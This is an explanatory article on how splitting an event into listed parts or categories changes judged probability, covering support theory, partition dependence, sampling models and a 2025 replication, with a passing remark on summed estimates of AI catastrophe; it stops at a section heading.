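# How splitting an event into parts changes its judged probability, and what this means for estimates of rare catastrophes

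## Why should it matter how an event is described?

People often need a probability that no formula or complete record can supply, such as the chance of a particular verdict, a successful operation or a recession next year. Psychologists call a person's estimate in such a case a judged or subjective probability. Experiments since the 1970s show that this estimate depends partly on how the event is described, even when two descriptions cover exactly the same cases.

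The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, whose paper *Support Theory* (1994) set out the leading account of the effect, found that people judged death from natural causes to be more likely when the category was split into parts. One group of participants estimated the probability that a death in the United States was due to each of three causes. They put cancer at 18%, heart attack at 22% and "other natural causes" at 33%, which adds up to 73%. Another group judged only "natural causes" as a whole and put it at 58%.

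Both groups were judging the same deaths, since natural causes consist of cancer, heart attack and all other natural causes, yet their totals differed by 15 percentage points. Different people answered the two questions, so no participant had to contradict themselves. The comparison doesn't show which total is more accurate. People who saw only the heading "natural causes" may have overlooked some ways of dying, or people who judged the parts may have overestimated each one.

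### What probability theory requires

In probability theory, an event has the same probability however it is described. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, give the example of "death due to an accident" and "death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident". Both phrases cover the same deaths, so they must have the same probability. Theorists call this property extensionality, after "extension", the logician's word for the set of things a term covers.

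A further rule, additivity, links a whole to its parts. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B)

The same holds for any number of parts. Someone who gives the three kinds of natural death probabilities of 18%, 22% and 33% must accept 73% for natural death as a whole, or take a total of 15 points off the parts to keep an estimate of 58%. Following both rules doesn't guarantee accuracy. A person who answered 2%, 3% and 5% for the parts and 10% for the whole would satisfy them and still greatly underestimate how many people die of natural causes.

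The probabilities of an event's parts add up to the probability of the whole only if the parts do not overlap. Suppose a city has a 10% chance of a flood this year, a 10% chance of a long power failure and a 4% chance of both. Its chance of at least one is 16% rather than 20%, because adding the first two figures counts the years with both disasters twice. An analyst who adds up overlapping scenarios will therefore get too high a total even if each estimate is accurate. Analysts need to check that the scenarios exclude one another before they attribute a high total to the way people judge probability.

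A partition is a set of categories that do not overlap and leave nothing out. Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, illustrates the idea with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' share prices. One partition divides its possible year-end values into below 7,000 and above 7,000. Another divides them into below 6,500, between 6,500 and 7,000, and above 7,000. "Above 7,000" is the same event in both, but based on earlier experiments, Suleymanov expects people to give it a much higher probability when it is one of two categories than when it is one of three.

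Nobody can list every way to die or every way for a company to fail, so partitions of open-ended questions usually end with a residual category such as "other natural causes" or "none of the above". A packed description gives only the heading of an event ("natural causes"), while an unpacked description lists some or all of its components. Judgments are subadditive when people give the whole a lower probability than the sum of its parts, as they did with natural death, and superadditive when they give it a higher one. Suleymanov notes that most of the experimental evidence is of subadditive judgments, though some researchers have reported superadditive ones.

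### Naming the parts and counting the categories

The causes-of-death result combines two changes, naming an event's parts and asking for a separate estimate of each. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, use homicide to distinguish them. A questioner can ask for the probability of "homicide", ask for a single probability of "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger", or ask for a separate probability for each kind and add the two. Support theory, Tversky and Koehler's account, predicts that the judged probability will generally rise, or at least not fall, from each of these ways of asking to the next.

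Eva and Brooks (1999) draw the same distinction for natural deaths in *Generating Support*. They use "implicit subadditivity" for the gap between the answer for the bare heading and the answer to a single question that lists the causes. They use "explicit subadditivity" for the gap between the answer to that single question and the sum of separate answers for each cause. The 58% is the answer for the bare heading, and the 73% is the sum of the separate answers. Without an answer to the single question that lists the causes, we can't tell how many of the 15 points came from naming the causes and how many from judging them one at a time.

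An invented example shows what the middle question adds. A ferry company asks three groups of staff, each in a different way, how likely its first sailing tomorrow is to leave late. The percentages are made up and show only the direction of the effect we would expect from the experiments.

| How the company asks | Categories that share the 100% | Average for "late" |
|---|---|---|
| Heading only | Late; on time | 10% |
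| Causes named, one answer | Late because of fog, engine trouble, a missing crew member or anything else; on time | 13% |
| Causes named, separate answers | Late because of fog; late because of engine trouble; late because of a missing crew member; late for any other reason; on time | 24% in total |

The estimate rises from 10% to 13% when only the description changes. The staff still divide their 100% between two categories, but the wording now reminds them of fog and engines. This three-point rise is an unpacking effect, a change in an event's judged probability when someone lists its components. The estimate then rises from 13% to 24% when the named causes stay the same but the number of categories goes from two to five, four of which belong to "late". This eleven-point rise is partition dependence, a change in judged probabilities when someone divides the same possibilities into different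 categories.

Partition dependence can also lower the figure. If the company kept "late" as one category but split "on time" by how full the boat was, the 100% would be divided among more categories, and the figure for "late" would probably fall. An analyst can therefore make a risk look larger by splitting up the ways it could happen, or smaller by splitting up the outcomes in which it doesn't.

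The two effects also seem to have partly different causes. Redelmeier and colleagues attribute unpacking to memory and attention, since a list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes the others more prominent. They compare a judged probability to the measured length of a coastline, which grows as the map becomes more detailed. Fox and Clemen, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), found that people's estimates drift towards an equal probability for each category listed (the "ignorance prior"), and that the prominence of named events cannot fully explain the drift. Researchers use these terms loosely, however. Suleymanov uses "partition dependence" for both effects, so an experiment's label does not always show which of the two changes the researcher made.

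Redelmeier and colleagues gave 59 junior doctors at Stanford a short description of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of the doctors divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same three categories plus appendicitis, kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. "None of the above" in the short list covers the same illnesses as the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" in the long list combined. Doctors with the short list gave those illnesses 50% on average, while doctors with the long list gave them 69%. The average for gastroenteritis, which was worded identically in both lists, was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

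Redelmeier and colleagues interpret this as unpacking, meaning that the longer list brought to mind diseases that the doctors had missed or underrated. But the longer list also raised the number of categories from three to six. Dividing the probability equally among the categories would have given gastroenteritis 33% in the short list and 17% in the long one, very close to the doctors' answers. The doctors did not simply divide it equally, since they gave the short list's "none of the above" 50% rather than 33%. Still, the experiment cannot separate the effect of naming diseases from the effect of adding categories.

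A list of scenarios usually gives people both reminders of how an event could happen and more blanks to fill in with probabilities. If an analyst estimating the probability that a bank will fail lists seven ways it could happen, the people answering get seven reminders and seven blanks. Both tend to raise the total probability of failure. The increase that comes from the reminders may well be an improvement, and Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to unpack broad categories so that they compare possibilities at a similar level of detail. The increase that comes from the number of blanks is harder to defend, because the analyst could have listed four scenarios or twelve without learning anything new about the bank.

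### Why small probabilities need separate treatment

Suppose that some way of asking adds two percentage points to people's answers. They then put an event with a true probability of 40% at 42%, and one with a true probability of 0.1% at 2.1%. The absolute error (the difference between the answer and the truth) is two percentage points in both cases. The relative error (that difference divided by the true probability) is 5% for the common event and 2,000% for the rare one, where the answer is 21 times the true figure.

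Which kind of error matters depends on how the estimate will be used. A firm facing a possible loss of $1 billion can justify spending up to $1 billion times the probability of the loss to remove the risk. Overestimating the probability by two percentage points always adds $20 million to that limit. If the true probability is 40%, the limit rises from $400 million to $420 million, which would change few decisions. If it is 0.1%, the limit rises from $1 million to $21 million, which could make a wasteful measure seem like good value or make the firm rank a minor danger above a serious one.

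The causes-of-death figures don't show how large the error would be for a rare event, because they fit very different rules. Judging the parts separately raised the total from 58% to 73%, an increase of 15 percentage points or a factor of about 1.26. If the effect multiplies, an event that people would judge at 0.1% as a whole rises to 0.126% when they judge its parts, which hardly matters. If the effect adds a fixed amount, the same 0.1% becomes 15.1%. The true effect could lie between these or follow some other rule, and finding out would require experiments on rare events.

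Most of the standard experiments were not designed to study rare events. In one experiment, Koehler and colleagues had 115 Stanford students and staff judge which of four social sciences a student was majoring in by circling a probability from 0% to 100%, in steps of 5%. This scale works well for probabilities near 25%, but a person who believed that something had a 0.1% chance could only circle 0% or overstate their belief at least fiftyfold.

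People also misjudge rare events for reasons unrelated to lists. *Judged frequency of lethal events*, by Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues, reports experiments in which people overestimated the frequency of rare causes of death and underestimated that of more common ones. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman reported in 2001 that people could not distinguish the relative safety of a chemical plant when its yearly chance of a catastrophic accident varied from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1 million. A high estimate for a rare event therefore doesn't prove that the event's description inflated the estimate. To show that, researchers have to describe the same event in two ways and compare people's estimates.

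Forecasters often estimate the probability of AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably lasting disaster caused by AI, by adding up the probabilities of separate scenarios. There are no past cases to check the total against. If ten scenarios add up to 5%, some of that 5% may come from evidence about AI and some from the decision to list ten scenarios.

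## Why does listing the causes of an event make it seem more likely?

Most models of judgment assume that people assign probabilities to events. Tversky and Koehler's support theory assumes instead that people assign them to descriptions of events, called hypotheses, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Narens (2003), in *A theory of belief*, gives an example with two dice. "The sum is 3" and "the product is 2" both describe a roll in which one die shows 1 and the other shows 2, but someone who hasn't noticed this may think one is more likely than the other.

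Every judgment in the theory compares two hypotheses. The focal hypothesis is the one whose probability the person is asked to judge, and the alternative is what must be true if the focal hypothesis is false. Each has a support value, s, which represents the strength of the evidence the person finds for it. Koehler and colleagues allow for very different kinds of evidence. Someone judging how a stranger died might rely on the national homicide rate, while someone judging whether Jim studies engineering might go by how closely he resembles their idea of an engineering student.

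The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total support:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If "engineering" has a support of 3 and "some other subject" has a support of 1, the person judges the probability of engineering to be 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. Only the ratio of the two values matters, so multiplying both by ten would give the same answer.

### What follows from the formula

If one group judges A against B and another judges B against A, the formula gives answers that add up to one:

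P(A, B) + P(B, A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)) + s(B) / (s(A) + s(B)) = 1

In support theory, the judged probabilities of a hypothesis and its alternative add up to 100%, a property called binary complementarity. This holds for any support values, provided that each hypothesis has the same support whether it is the one being judged or the alternative. Experiments with pairs of simple hypotheses have mostly agreed with this, although Narens describes later ones in which the two judgments added up to less than 100%.

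People's probabilities for a hypothesis and its alternative may add up to 100% partly because they are asked for numbers. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty* argues that a person who gives a numerical probability is in effect dividing 100 points between the two hypotheses. This draws attention to the alternative and makes the person more likely to weigh the evidence for both. If so, answers that add up to 100% don't prove that people's feelings of certainty were balanced in the same way before they were asked for a number.

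The formula can be tested, because no choice of support values will make it fit every possible set of answers. The odds of A against B (the probability of A divided by the probability of B) equal s(A)/s(B), so the odds of A against C must equal the odds of A against B multiplied by the odds of B against C. Suppose that a parcel has not arrived, and someone thinks theft is twice as likely as a wrong address and a wrong address is three times as likely as a fire in the van. According to the formula, they should think theft is six times as likely as a fire, and give it a probability of 6/7, or 86%, when those are the only two possibilities. A different answer would count against the theory. Researchers can also ask a separate group to rate the strength of the evidence directly and check whether the ratings predict the probabilities.

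Nothing so far makes a list raise an answer. For that, Tversky and Koehler added an assumption about how the support for a whole relates to the support for its parts. In its current form, for an event A with two parts A1 and A2 that do not overlap, the assumption is:

s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

This puts the earlier homicide example into symbols. The left-hand inequality represents the increase in judged probability from naming the kinds of homicide within one question, and the right-hand inequality represents the further increase from asking about each kind separately. Koehler and colleagues infer that people seem to form one overall impression of a compound hypothesis instead of adding up its components, and that this impression leaves out some of the evidence for the individual components.

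### The 1997 revision

The second inequality was an equality in the original theory. Tversky and Koehler assumed in 1994 that the support for an explicit list was exactly the sum of the supports for its items. On that version, naming the parts accounted for the whole increase in judged probability, and asking about each part separately did not increase it further.

Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky changed this in *Unpacking, Repacking, and Anchoring* (1997), after noticing that people sometimes gave a list a lower probability than the sum of its separately judged items. They suggested that people may "repack" a list by merging its items back into a single idea, or may anchor on one item and adjust too little for the others. According to Narens, the revision also made explicit a condition that the 1994 paper had only assumed, which is that the person must recognise that the list covers the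 same event as the heading. Someone who didn't know that "homicide" consists of killings by acquaintances and killings by strangers would have no reason to treat the two descriptions as equivalent.

In one of their experiments, participants judged how likely it was that a death was a homicide rather than an accident. Some read "homicide", and others read "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger". Those who read the longer description gave the higher probability, as the left-hand inequality predicts. In another problem, about a trial, people judged "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" more likely than the equivalent "not a guilty verdict".

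These two results provide much of the evidence that wording alone can raise an event's judged probability, and that evidence is more limited than the theory's reputation suggests. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) point out in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* that Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted such an increase three times and found it twice. In Hadjichristidis and colleagues' own experiments, a list sometimes lowered the judged probability. Much broader evidence supports the increase from judging the parts separately.

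### A worked example

Suppose the missing parcel was either stolen or lost, and a customer assigns a support of 4 to "stolen" and 6 to "lost". Someone could have stolen it from the doorstep or at the depot. It could also have been lost because the courier delivered it to the wrong address or the label came off. The support values below are invented, but they obey the inequalities.

| Focal hypothesis | Alternative | Focal support | Alternative support | Answer |
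|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen | Lost | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Taken from the doorstep or at the depot | Lost | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Stolen | Wrong address or missing label | 4 | 12 | 25% |
| Taken from the doorstep or at the depot | Wrong address or missing label | 6 | 12 | 33% |

Listing the kinds of theft raises the judged probability of theft from 40% to 50%, while listing the kinds of loss lowers it to 25%, even though the facts about the parcel are the same in every row. A courier company that wanted customers to blame thieves would therefore list the kinds of theft but not the kinds of loss. Listing both does not restore the original 40%, because in this example it adds proportionally more support to "lost" than to "stolen".

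Suppose the customer instead answers a separate question about each kind of theft and gives each a support of 4. The alternative to doorstep theft is "something else happened", which covers both depot theft and loss. If the customer gave those two possibilities their full support, the alternative would have a support of 4 + 6 = 10. Each kind of theft would then get a probability of 4/14, or 29%, for a total of 57%. This is higher than the 50% from the single question because the two thefts have a combined support of 8 when the customer judges them separately, but only 6 when they appear in one list.

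The total can rise further because "something else happened" is itself a packed description. If its support is 8 instead of 10, each kind of theft gets a probability of 4/12, or 33%, and the total reaches 67%. Separate questions can therefore inflate a total both by bringing out more of the evidence for each part and by comparing each part with a vague alternative.

Under this formula, listing the parts of the focal hypothesis multiplies its odds by the ratio of its new support to its old support. If a rare event has a support of 1 against 999, its judged probability is 0.1%, and a list that doubles its support raises this to about 0.2%. The theory sets no upper limit on the ratio of new to old support, which depends on how much people failed to think of when they saw only the heading.

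### Totals above 100%

The vague alternative matters most when researchers ask people to judge each possibility in turn. *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) considers five films nominated for the best picture Oscar. Exactly one will win, so the five probabilities must add up to 100%. But a person judging one film compares it with the residual hypothesis that it will not win, which groups the other four films together.

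If five films have equal support, and a fraction d of the other four films' support remains when they are grouped together, each film gets a probability of 1/(1 + 4d). If grouping doesn't reduce their support, d is 1, so each film gets 20% and the total is 100%. If grouping halves their support, d is 0.5, so each film gets 33% and the total is 167%.

When people compare two specific hypotheses, such as one film against one other film, the probabilities they give typically add up to 100%. Brenner and Koehler therefore reject the simpler explanation that people favour whatever hypothesis the questioner mentions, since that would push these totals above 100% too. The totals exceed 100% when several possibilities share one side of the comparison, which suggests that packing possibilities together reduces their support.

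They then asked whether packing weakens all the hidden possibilities equally. Their method gives each possibility its own discount. In a four-way election, for example, the support for "the incumbent loses" is a weighted sum of the supports for the three challengers. In four experiments, the discount depended on both the possibility and the residual that contained it. A model with these separate discounts accounted for nearly all the variation in people's probability judgments.

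The residual might matter because people examine it more closely when the focal hypothesis is weak. In the election, someone judging a popular incumbent may think of reasons the incumbent might lose, such as a business scandal, without considering each challenger's strengths. Someone judging a weak challenger is more likely to consider the stronger candidates one by one.

### Memory, attention and hints

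Support theorists use memory and attention to explain why listing an event's parts raises its judged probability, as Redelmeier and colleagues did for the doctors' diagnoses. In the trial problem, someone who reads "not a guilty verdict" may think only of acquittal and forget that a jury can fail to agree. In the homicide problem, "by an acquaintance" may bring to mind crimes of passion that the word "homicide" alone did not.

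Listing causes can raise an estimate by reminding people of a cause they had forgotten or by drawing more attention to one they had already considered. Someone who had forgotten about hung juries should raise their estimate when the list mentions them, but someone who had already allowed for them has no new reason to. An experimenter can't tell from the estimate alone whether memory or attention raised it.

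Koehler and colleagues found indirect evidence that people think of a broad category through its most fitting members. They asked 46 Stanford students to rate, from 0 to 10, how closely academic fields were related. French literature scored 3.50 for relatedness to sociology, its closest match among four social sciences, and averaged 2.80 across all four. Its rating for "the social sciences as a whole" was 3.36, closer to the best match than to the average. The other courses generally followed the same pattern. If people judge a category mainly by its best example, they will give the less obvious members too little weight until someone names them.

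A competing explanation does not assume failures of memory or attention. People may reasonably assume that a questioner has a reason for asking. If a doctor asks how likely it is that a patient has malaria, the person answering could sensibly take the question as a sign that malaria is a serious possibility and raise their estimate. Someone asked separately about many diseases would raise each estimate for the same reason, and the total would exceed 100%.

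Tversky and Koehler tested this with a question that could not give such a hint. They asked participants to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples who have exactly that many children. A participant whose number ended in 3 estimated the percentage with three children, and could see that the choice of three was arbitrary. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%, so hints cannot be the whole explanation.

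The experiment does not settle the matter for lists within a single question. Someone who reads "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" may still wonder why the questioner gave so much detail and take it as a sign that homicide deserves attention. The experimenter still chooses the words of the list, even when a telephone digit determines which question a person answers.

### Frequencies instead of single cases

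The couples question asked for a percentage of a population, while most of the other problems asked for the probability of a single case, such as one person's death. *Support Theory* reports that the gap between the estimate for a whole and the sum of the estimates for its parts is smaller for frequencies than for single-case probabilities. This is probably because people asked about 1,000 deaths tend to imagine them sorted into groups, whereas people asked about one death tend to form a general impression of that case.

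Asking for frequencies instead of probabilities reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Subadditivity in Memory for Personal Events* found the same gap when people estimated how often things had happened in their own lives. Their estimates for specific events added up to more than their estimate for the broader category, even when the specific events made up only part of it. A comparable case would be a person who remembers 12 dinners with friends and 10 with colleagues last year but estimates only 18 dinners in company overall, even though that total should also include family dinners. Participants were estimating their own experiences, which suggests that the effect can occur without ignorance of the subject.

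### Evidence that fits every possibility

New evidence can raise the total of the judged probabilities even when the questions stay the same. If a detective learns that all five suspects in a murder had a motive, support for each suspect's guilt may increase. Under probability theory, though, if exactly one of them did it, raising one suspect's probability of guilt must lower at least one other's.

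In the study with five suspects, one version of a crime story gave only slight evidence against each person, and another gave stronger evidence against all of them. The judged probabilities of guilt added up to more with the stronger evidence, although both versions had only one murderer. Koehler and colleagues call this rise in the total the enhancement effect.

The basic formula does not predict this. If the support for every suspect doubles and d stays the same, the doubling cancels out and all the probabilities stay where they were. Koehler and colleagues therefore added an assumption that the discount grows with the support for the focal hypothesis:

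d = 1 − b × s(A)

Here b is a positive number that researchers estimate from the data. If b is 0.05 and each of the five suspects has a support of 2, d is 0.9 and the probabilities total 109%. If new evidence raises each support to 8, d falls to 0.6 and the total rises to 147%. Each suspect's judged probability of guilt rises from 22% to 29%, even though the new evidence doesn't favor any suspect over the others.

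The experiment in which 115 Stanford students and staff judged a student's major tested the same idea with courses instead of clues. Participants knew that each student was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. They were also told one course the student had taken, either statistics, Western civilisation, French literature or modern physics. Every participant judged all 16 combinations of course and major. The instructions included a reminder that giving one major 35% left 65% for the others.

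Only 7 of the 115 participants gave probabilities that totalled 100% or less. The totals were higher for statistics and Western civilisation than for French literature and physics. The 46 students who rated the fields had found the first two fairly close to the four majors, with average scores of 7.3 and 6.5, and the other two much more distant, at 2.8 and 2.0. Knowing that a student took statistics made each major seem to fit better, even though the student could have only one of them.

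This result also counts against some other theories that let probabilities depart from the usual rules. In Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions, a person can hold back some belief when the evidence is weak, so the total starts at or below 100% and rises towards it as evidence accumulates. The participants' totals instead started above 100% and rose further.

In Koehler and colleagues' equation, d is close to 1 when the support for the focal hypothesis is close to zero, so people should give the alternative nearly all the support that its parts would have separately. This is encouraging for judgments of unlikely events, but only those that also seem unlikely to the person judging them, because support measures how strong the evidence feels. A detailed story about a dam collapsing may make the collapse feel well supported to a reader even if engineers put its yearly chance at one in 100,000.

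### Could random error produce the same pattern?

*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) explains totals above 100% by random error in memory, without needing anything like support. In this account, people estimate a probability by recalling cases and counting those that match, but they sometimes miscount a case. When an event is uncommon, most cases don't match, so more are wrongly counted as matches than wrongly left out, and the estimate is too high on average. Each part's estimate adds its own error, so the gap between the total for the parts and the estimate for the whole grows with the number of parts.

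*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* reaches a similar result by a different route. In this model a person brings N cases to mind and then moves the answer towards 50%, as if they had also seen a few imaginary cases for and against the event. With a imaginary cases on each side, the average answer for an event of probability P is:

(N × P + a) / (N + 2a)

If a person considers 8 cases and adds 1 imaginary case in which the event happens and 1 in which it doesn't, the model predicts an average estimate of 42% for an event with a probability of 40%. If that event is split into four parts of 10% each, the average estimate for each part is 18%, and the four add up to 72%. When two events cover all the possibilities, the upward error on one cancels the downward error on the other, so the estimates add up to 100% on average. The model therefore reproduces both binary complementarity and the higher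 totals for longer lists, without assuming that a packed description loses support.

This calculation doesn't explain why naming the parts within a single question would raise the answer, since the formula depends only on the event's probability, which the wording doesn't change. Memory and attention remain the more natural explanation for results like the homicide one. For separate questions, however, both accounts offer an explanation, and they imply different errors for rare events. In support theory, listing an event's parts multiplies its odds. In the sampling model, each extra question adds a roughly fixed amount to the total. With 98 cases in mind, plus one imaginary case for the event and one against it, a person would judge an event of probability 0.1% to have a probability of about 1.1%. If the event were split into ten equal parts, that person's estimates for the parts would add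 up to about 10.1%.

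## Why does the number of categories offered change the answer?

In the sampling model, every answer moves towards 50%, however many categories the questioner offers. Craig Fox of the University of California, Los Angeles, and colleagues argue that answers move instead towards the ignorance prior, the equal share that someone who knew nothing about the categories would give each one. That share is 50% with two categories and 10% with ten.

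Fox, David Bardolet and Daniel Lieb describe how this might happen in a chapter of Zwick and Rapoport's *Experimental Business Research* (2005). A person starts by dividing the probability equally among the categories, then adjusts each figure for what they know about that category, but not by enough. The equal division follows the principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally likely when nobody can tell them apart. The weak adjustment fits Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1974 observation that people who start from one number and revise it usually end up too close to it.

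### Two possibilities or seven

Fox and Rottenstreich, in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003), changed the number of categories without listing them. They asked one group of University of Chicago undergraduates for the probability that "Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week", which readers can easily divide into "it will" and "it won't". They asked another group for the probability that "the hottest day of the week will be Sunday", which brings all seven days to mind. Dividing the probability equally among the possibilities would give Sunday 50% in the first case and 14% in the second. The median answers were 30% for the first wording and 15% for the second.

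Everyone knows the days of the week, so the seven-way wording can't have reminded the students of a possibility they had forgotten. It also led to more sensible answers. The probabilities for the seven days should add up to 100%, and seven answers of 15% add up to 105%, while seven answers of 30% would add up to 210%.

To check whether questions about a whole set of candidates simply make people give lower numbers, Fox and Rottenstreich asked 42 people how likely it was that the warmest day of the week would fall on a weekday. Here the two-way division still gives 50%, but the seven-way division gives 5/7, or 71%. The average answers were 61% with the two-way wording and 72% with the seven-way wording, according to *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025), which compiled the original results before repeating the experiments. The seven-way wording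 raised the answer this time, as the theory predicts.

In another experiment, 73 people read part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant, K.T., and estimated her chance of an offer. Even with this evidence, their answers depended on the wording. The median was 40% when the question suggested that K.T. would or wouldn't get an offer, and 23% when it suggested a comparison with the other applicants. In Ding and Feldman's version, the company plans to make offers to 10 of its 100 applicants, so the equal share of 10% is also the actual success rate. The second group may therefore have given lower answers because they paid more attention to the success rate, which would be reasonable.

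A person's estimate depends on the categories they have in mind, which an experimenter can influence but not see. Fox and Levav, in *Partition–Edit–Count* (2004), suggest that people fall back on two categories, the event happening or not happening, because that division is always available. They mention college students who, when asked their chance of getting cancer by the age of 40, often answered 50% because it would either happen or not. People use more categories when a questioner lists them, when the wording suggests a set of similar candidates, or when the subject has obvious divisions.

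In an experiment by Fox and Levav, people judged probability by counting cards. The experimenter shuffled five cards, one of them an ace, and dealt two to the participant and three to himself, so his chance of holding the ace was 3/5. He then looked at his own cards and, in some conditions, turned one or two of them face up after promising that they would not be the ace. This doesn't change his chance, because he always holds at least two cards that aren't the ace. But participants' median estimate of that chance matched his share of the cards still face down: 3/5 when he turned up none, 1/2 when he turned up one and 1/3 when he turned up two.

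In a second version, the experimenter identified two cards as not being the ace, either by turning them over or by pointing at them. When he turned them over, 66% of participants answered 1/3 and 8% gave the correct answer, 3/5. When he pointed, 48% answered 1/3 and 26% answered 3/5. Both groups had the same information, but people were less likely to drop the two cards from their count when all five were face down.

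### Two formulas for the pull

Researchers have turned the idea into two formulas. The simpler one is a weighted average of the equal share and the probability that the evidence suggests:

P = w/n + (1 − w) × p

A person's answer, P, can be modeled as P = w(1/n) + (1 − w)p, where n is the number of categories and p is the probability they would give if they used only the evidence. The weight w measures how strongly the answer is pulled toward 1/n. If w is 0, the person answers p, and if it is 1, they answer 1/n whatever they know. Clemen and Ulu proposed a linear model of this kind in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008).

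Suppose the evidence suggests 30% and w is 0.3. With two categories, the answer is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 30% = 36%. With ten, it is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 30% = 24%. The same belief therefore leads to an answer above 30% with two categories and below 30% with ten. If the event covers several categories, their equal shares add up. For an event that covers four of five categories, the shares add up to 80%, so the total for its four parts would be 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 30% = 45%.

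Fox and Rottenstreich preferred a formula that uses odds:

odds(P) = (prior odds)^w × (evidence odds)^(1 − w)

The prior odds are the number of categories in which the event happens divided by the number in which it doesn't. Fox and Levav use λ for the weight on the evidence, so their λ equals 1 − w. Psychologists call this formula the log-odds form because taking logarithms turns it into a weighted average like the first formula.

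In the same example, the evidence odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. With two categories, the prior odds are 1, and the log-odds formula gives 36%. With ten categories, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and the formula gives 22%. The linear formula gives nearly the same results here, but the two diverge for rare events. If p is zero, the linear formula still gives w/n, while the log-odds formula gives zero.

We can roughly estimate w from two answers to the same question. If both groups of students had the same evidence about Sunday's weather, p is the same for both and cancels out when we subtract one answer from the other. In the linear formula, w is then the difference between the answers divided by the difference between the equal shares. The answers differed by 15 percentage points and the shares by about 36, so w is 0.42. The value of p that fits both answers is 16%, close to one in seven.

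We cannot tell from an average whether everyone behaves in this way. If 30% of people answered 1/n without thinking and the other 70% relied only on the evidence, the average answer would be the same as if everyone had a w of 0.3. The difference matters to anyone using the estimates, because it is easier to discard the guessers' answers than to correct a distortion in everyone's.

Fox and Levav's question about baseball provides some evidence. They told 71 business students that the Los Angeles Dodgers had won 65 games and lost 54, that their opponents had the reverse record, and that the teams would play twice that weekend. One group estimated the probability that the Dodgers would win both games, given that they won at least one. The other group estimated the same probability, given that the Dodgers did "not lose both Saturday's game and Sunday's game". The two wordings mean the same thing,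 but the first suggests two possibilities (they win both or they don't), while the second suggests three (they win both, only Saturday's or only Sunday's).

With the first wording, 70% of students gave an answer from 50% to 75%, compared with 44% with the second. Most answers were not exactly 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, which suggests that most students took the teams' records into account. But 35% of the first group and 22% of the second gave one of those fractions, and these answers could account for much of the difference between the groups. The wording may therefore have shifted students' answers in general, or only those of a minority who guessed.

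### The 2025 replication

The 2003 experiments had only 42 to 144 participants each. Ding and Feldman repeated four of the five with 603 Americans recruited online, and registered their plan before collecting data. Each participant answered all the questions in either the two-way or the many-way wording. The sports question was about the University of Michigan's chance of winning a women's lacrosse scoring title against six other teams. The stock question was about the chance that IBM's share price would rise more the next day than that of any other company in the 30-member Dow Jones index.

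| Question | Equal share, two-way | Equal share, many-way | Median, two-way | Median, many-way | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% | 14% | 23.75% | 15% | 0.013 |
| Michigan wins the title | 50% | 14% | 20% | 15% | 0.021 |
| IBM's shares rise most | 50% | 3% | 10% | 5% | 0.092 |
| Warmest day is a weekday | 50% | 71% | 60% | 71% | below 0.001 |
| K.T. gets a job offer | 50% | 10% | 70% | 50% | below 0.001 |

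The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the wording had no effect. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. All five medians moved in the predicted direction. The weekday and job-offer results are the strongest. The sports result depends on the statistical test. Comparing the averages, 28% and 25%, gave a p-value of 0.075. The stock question showed no reliable effect on any of the main tests.

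The stock result may mean people already had thirty companies in mind under both wordings. About 41% of each group gave an answer of 8% or less, close to the equal share of 1/30. Among participants who answered this question first, the averages did differ between the two wordings (22% and 14%), but only one of two tests met the strict standard Ding and Feldman had set for this extra analysis. They suspect people may think differently about financial questions, but two financial items are too few to show this.

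In the second financial item, participants chose between a certain $10 and a bet that paid $50 if IBM's shares rose the most that day. In 2003, 23% of those who read the two-way wording took the bet, compared with 11% of those who read the thirty-way wording. In 2025 the figures were 21% and 24%, a small and unreliable difference in the opposite direction. Fox and Rottenstreich had paid some participants according to their choices, while Ding and Feldman paid everyone a fixed amount. The choice is also an insensitive measure of judged probability, because the bet is worth more than $10 on average only if IBM's chance is above 20%. A person whose estimate fell from 10% to 5% would have no reason to change their choice.

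For the weekday question, the difference between the average answers fell from 0.87 standard deviations in the original to 0.48 in the replication. For the job offer, it fell only from 0.47 to 0.40. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful because three of the four experiments showed an effect. However, they decided only after seeing the data that the experiment with the Sunday, sports and stock questions would count as a success if two of the three questions showed an effect. FORRT's page on *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, part of an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as "mixed". The evidence supports an effect of wording on stated probabilities, though a smaller one than the 2003 figures suggested. It does not support an effect on choices.

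### How much knowledge helps

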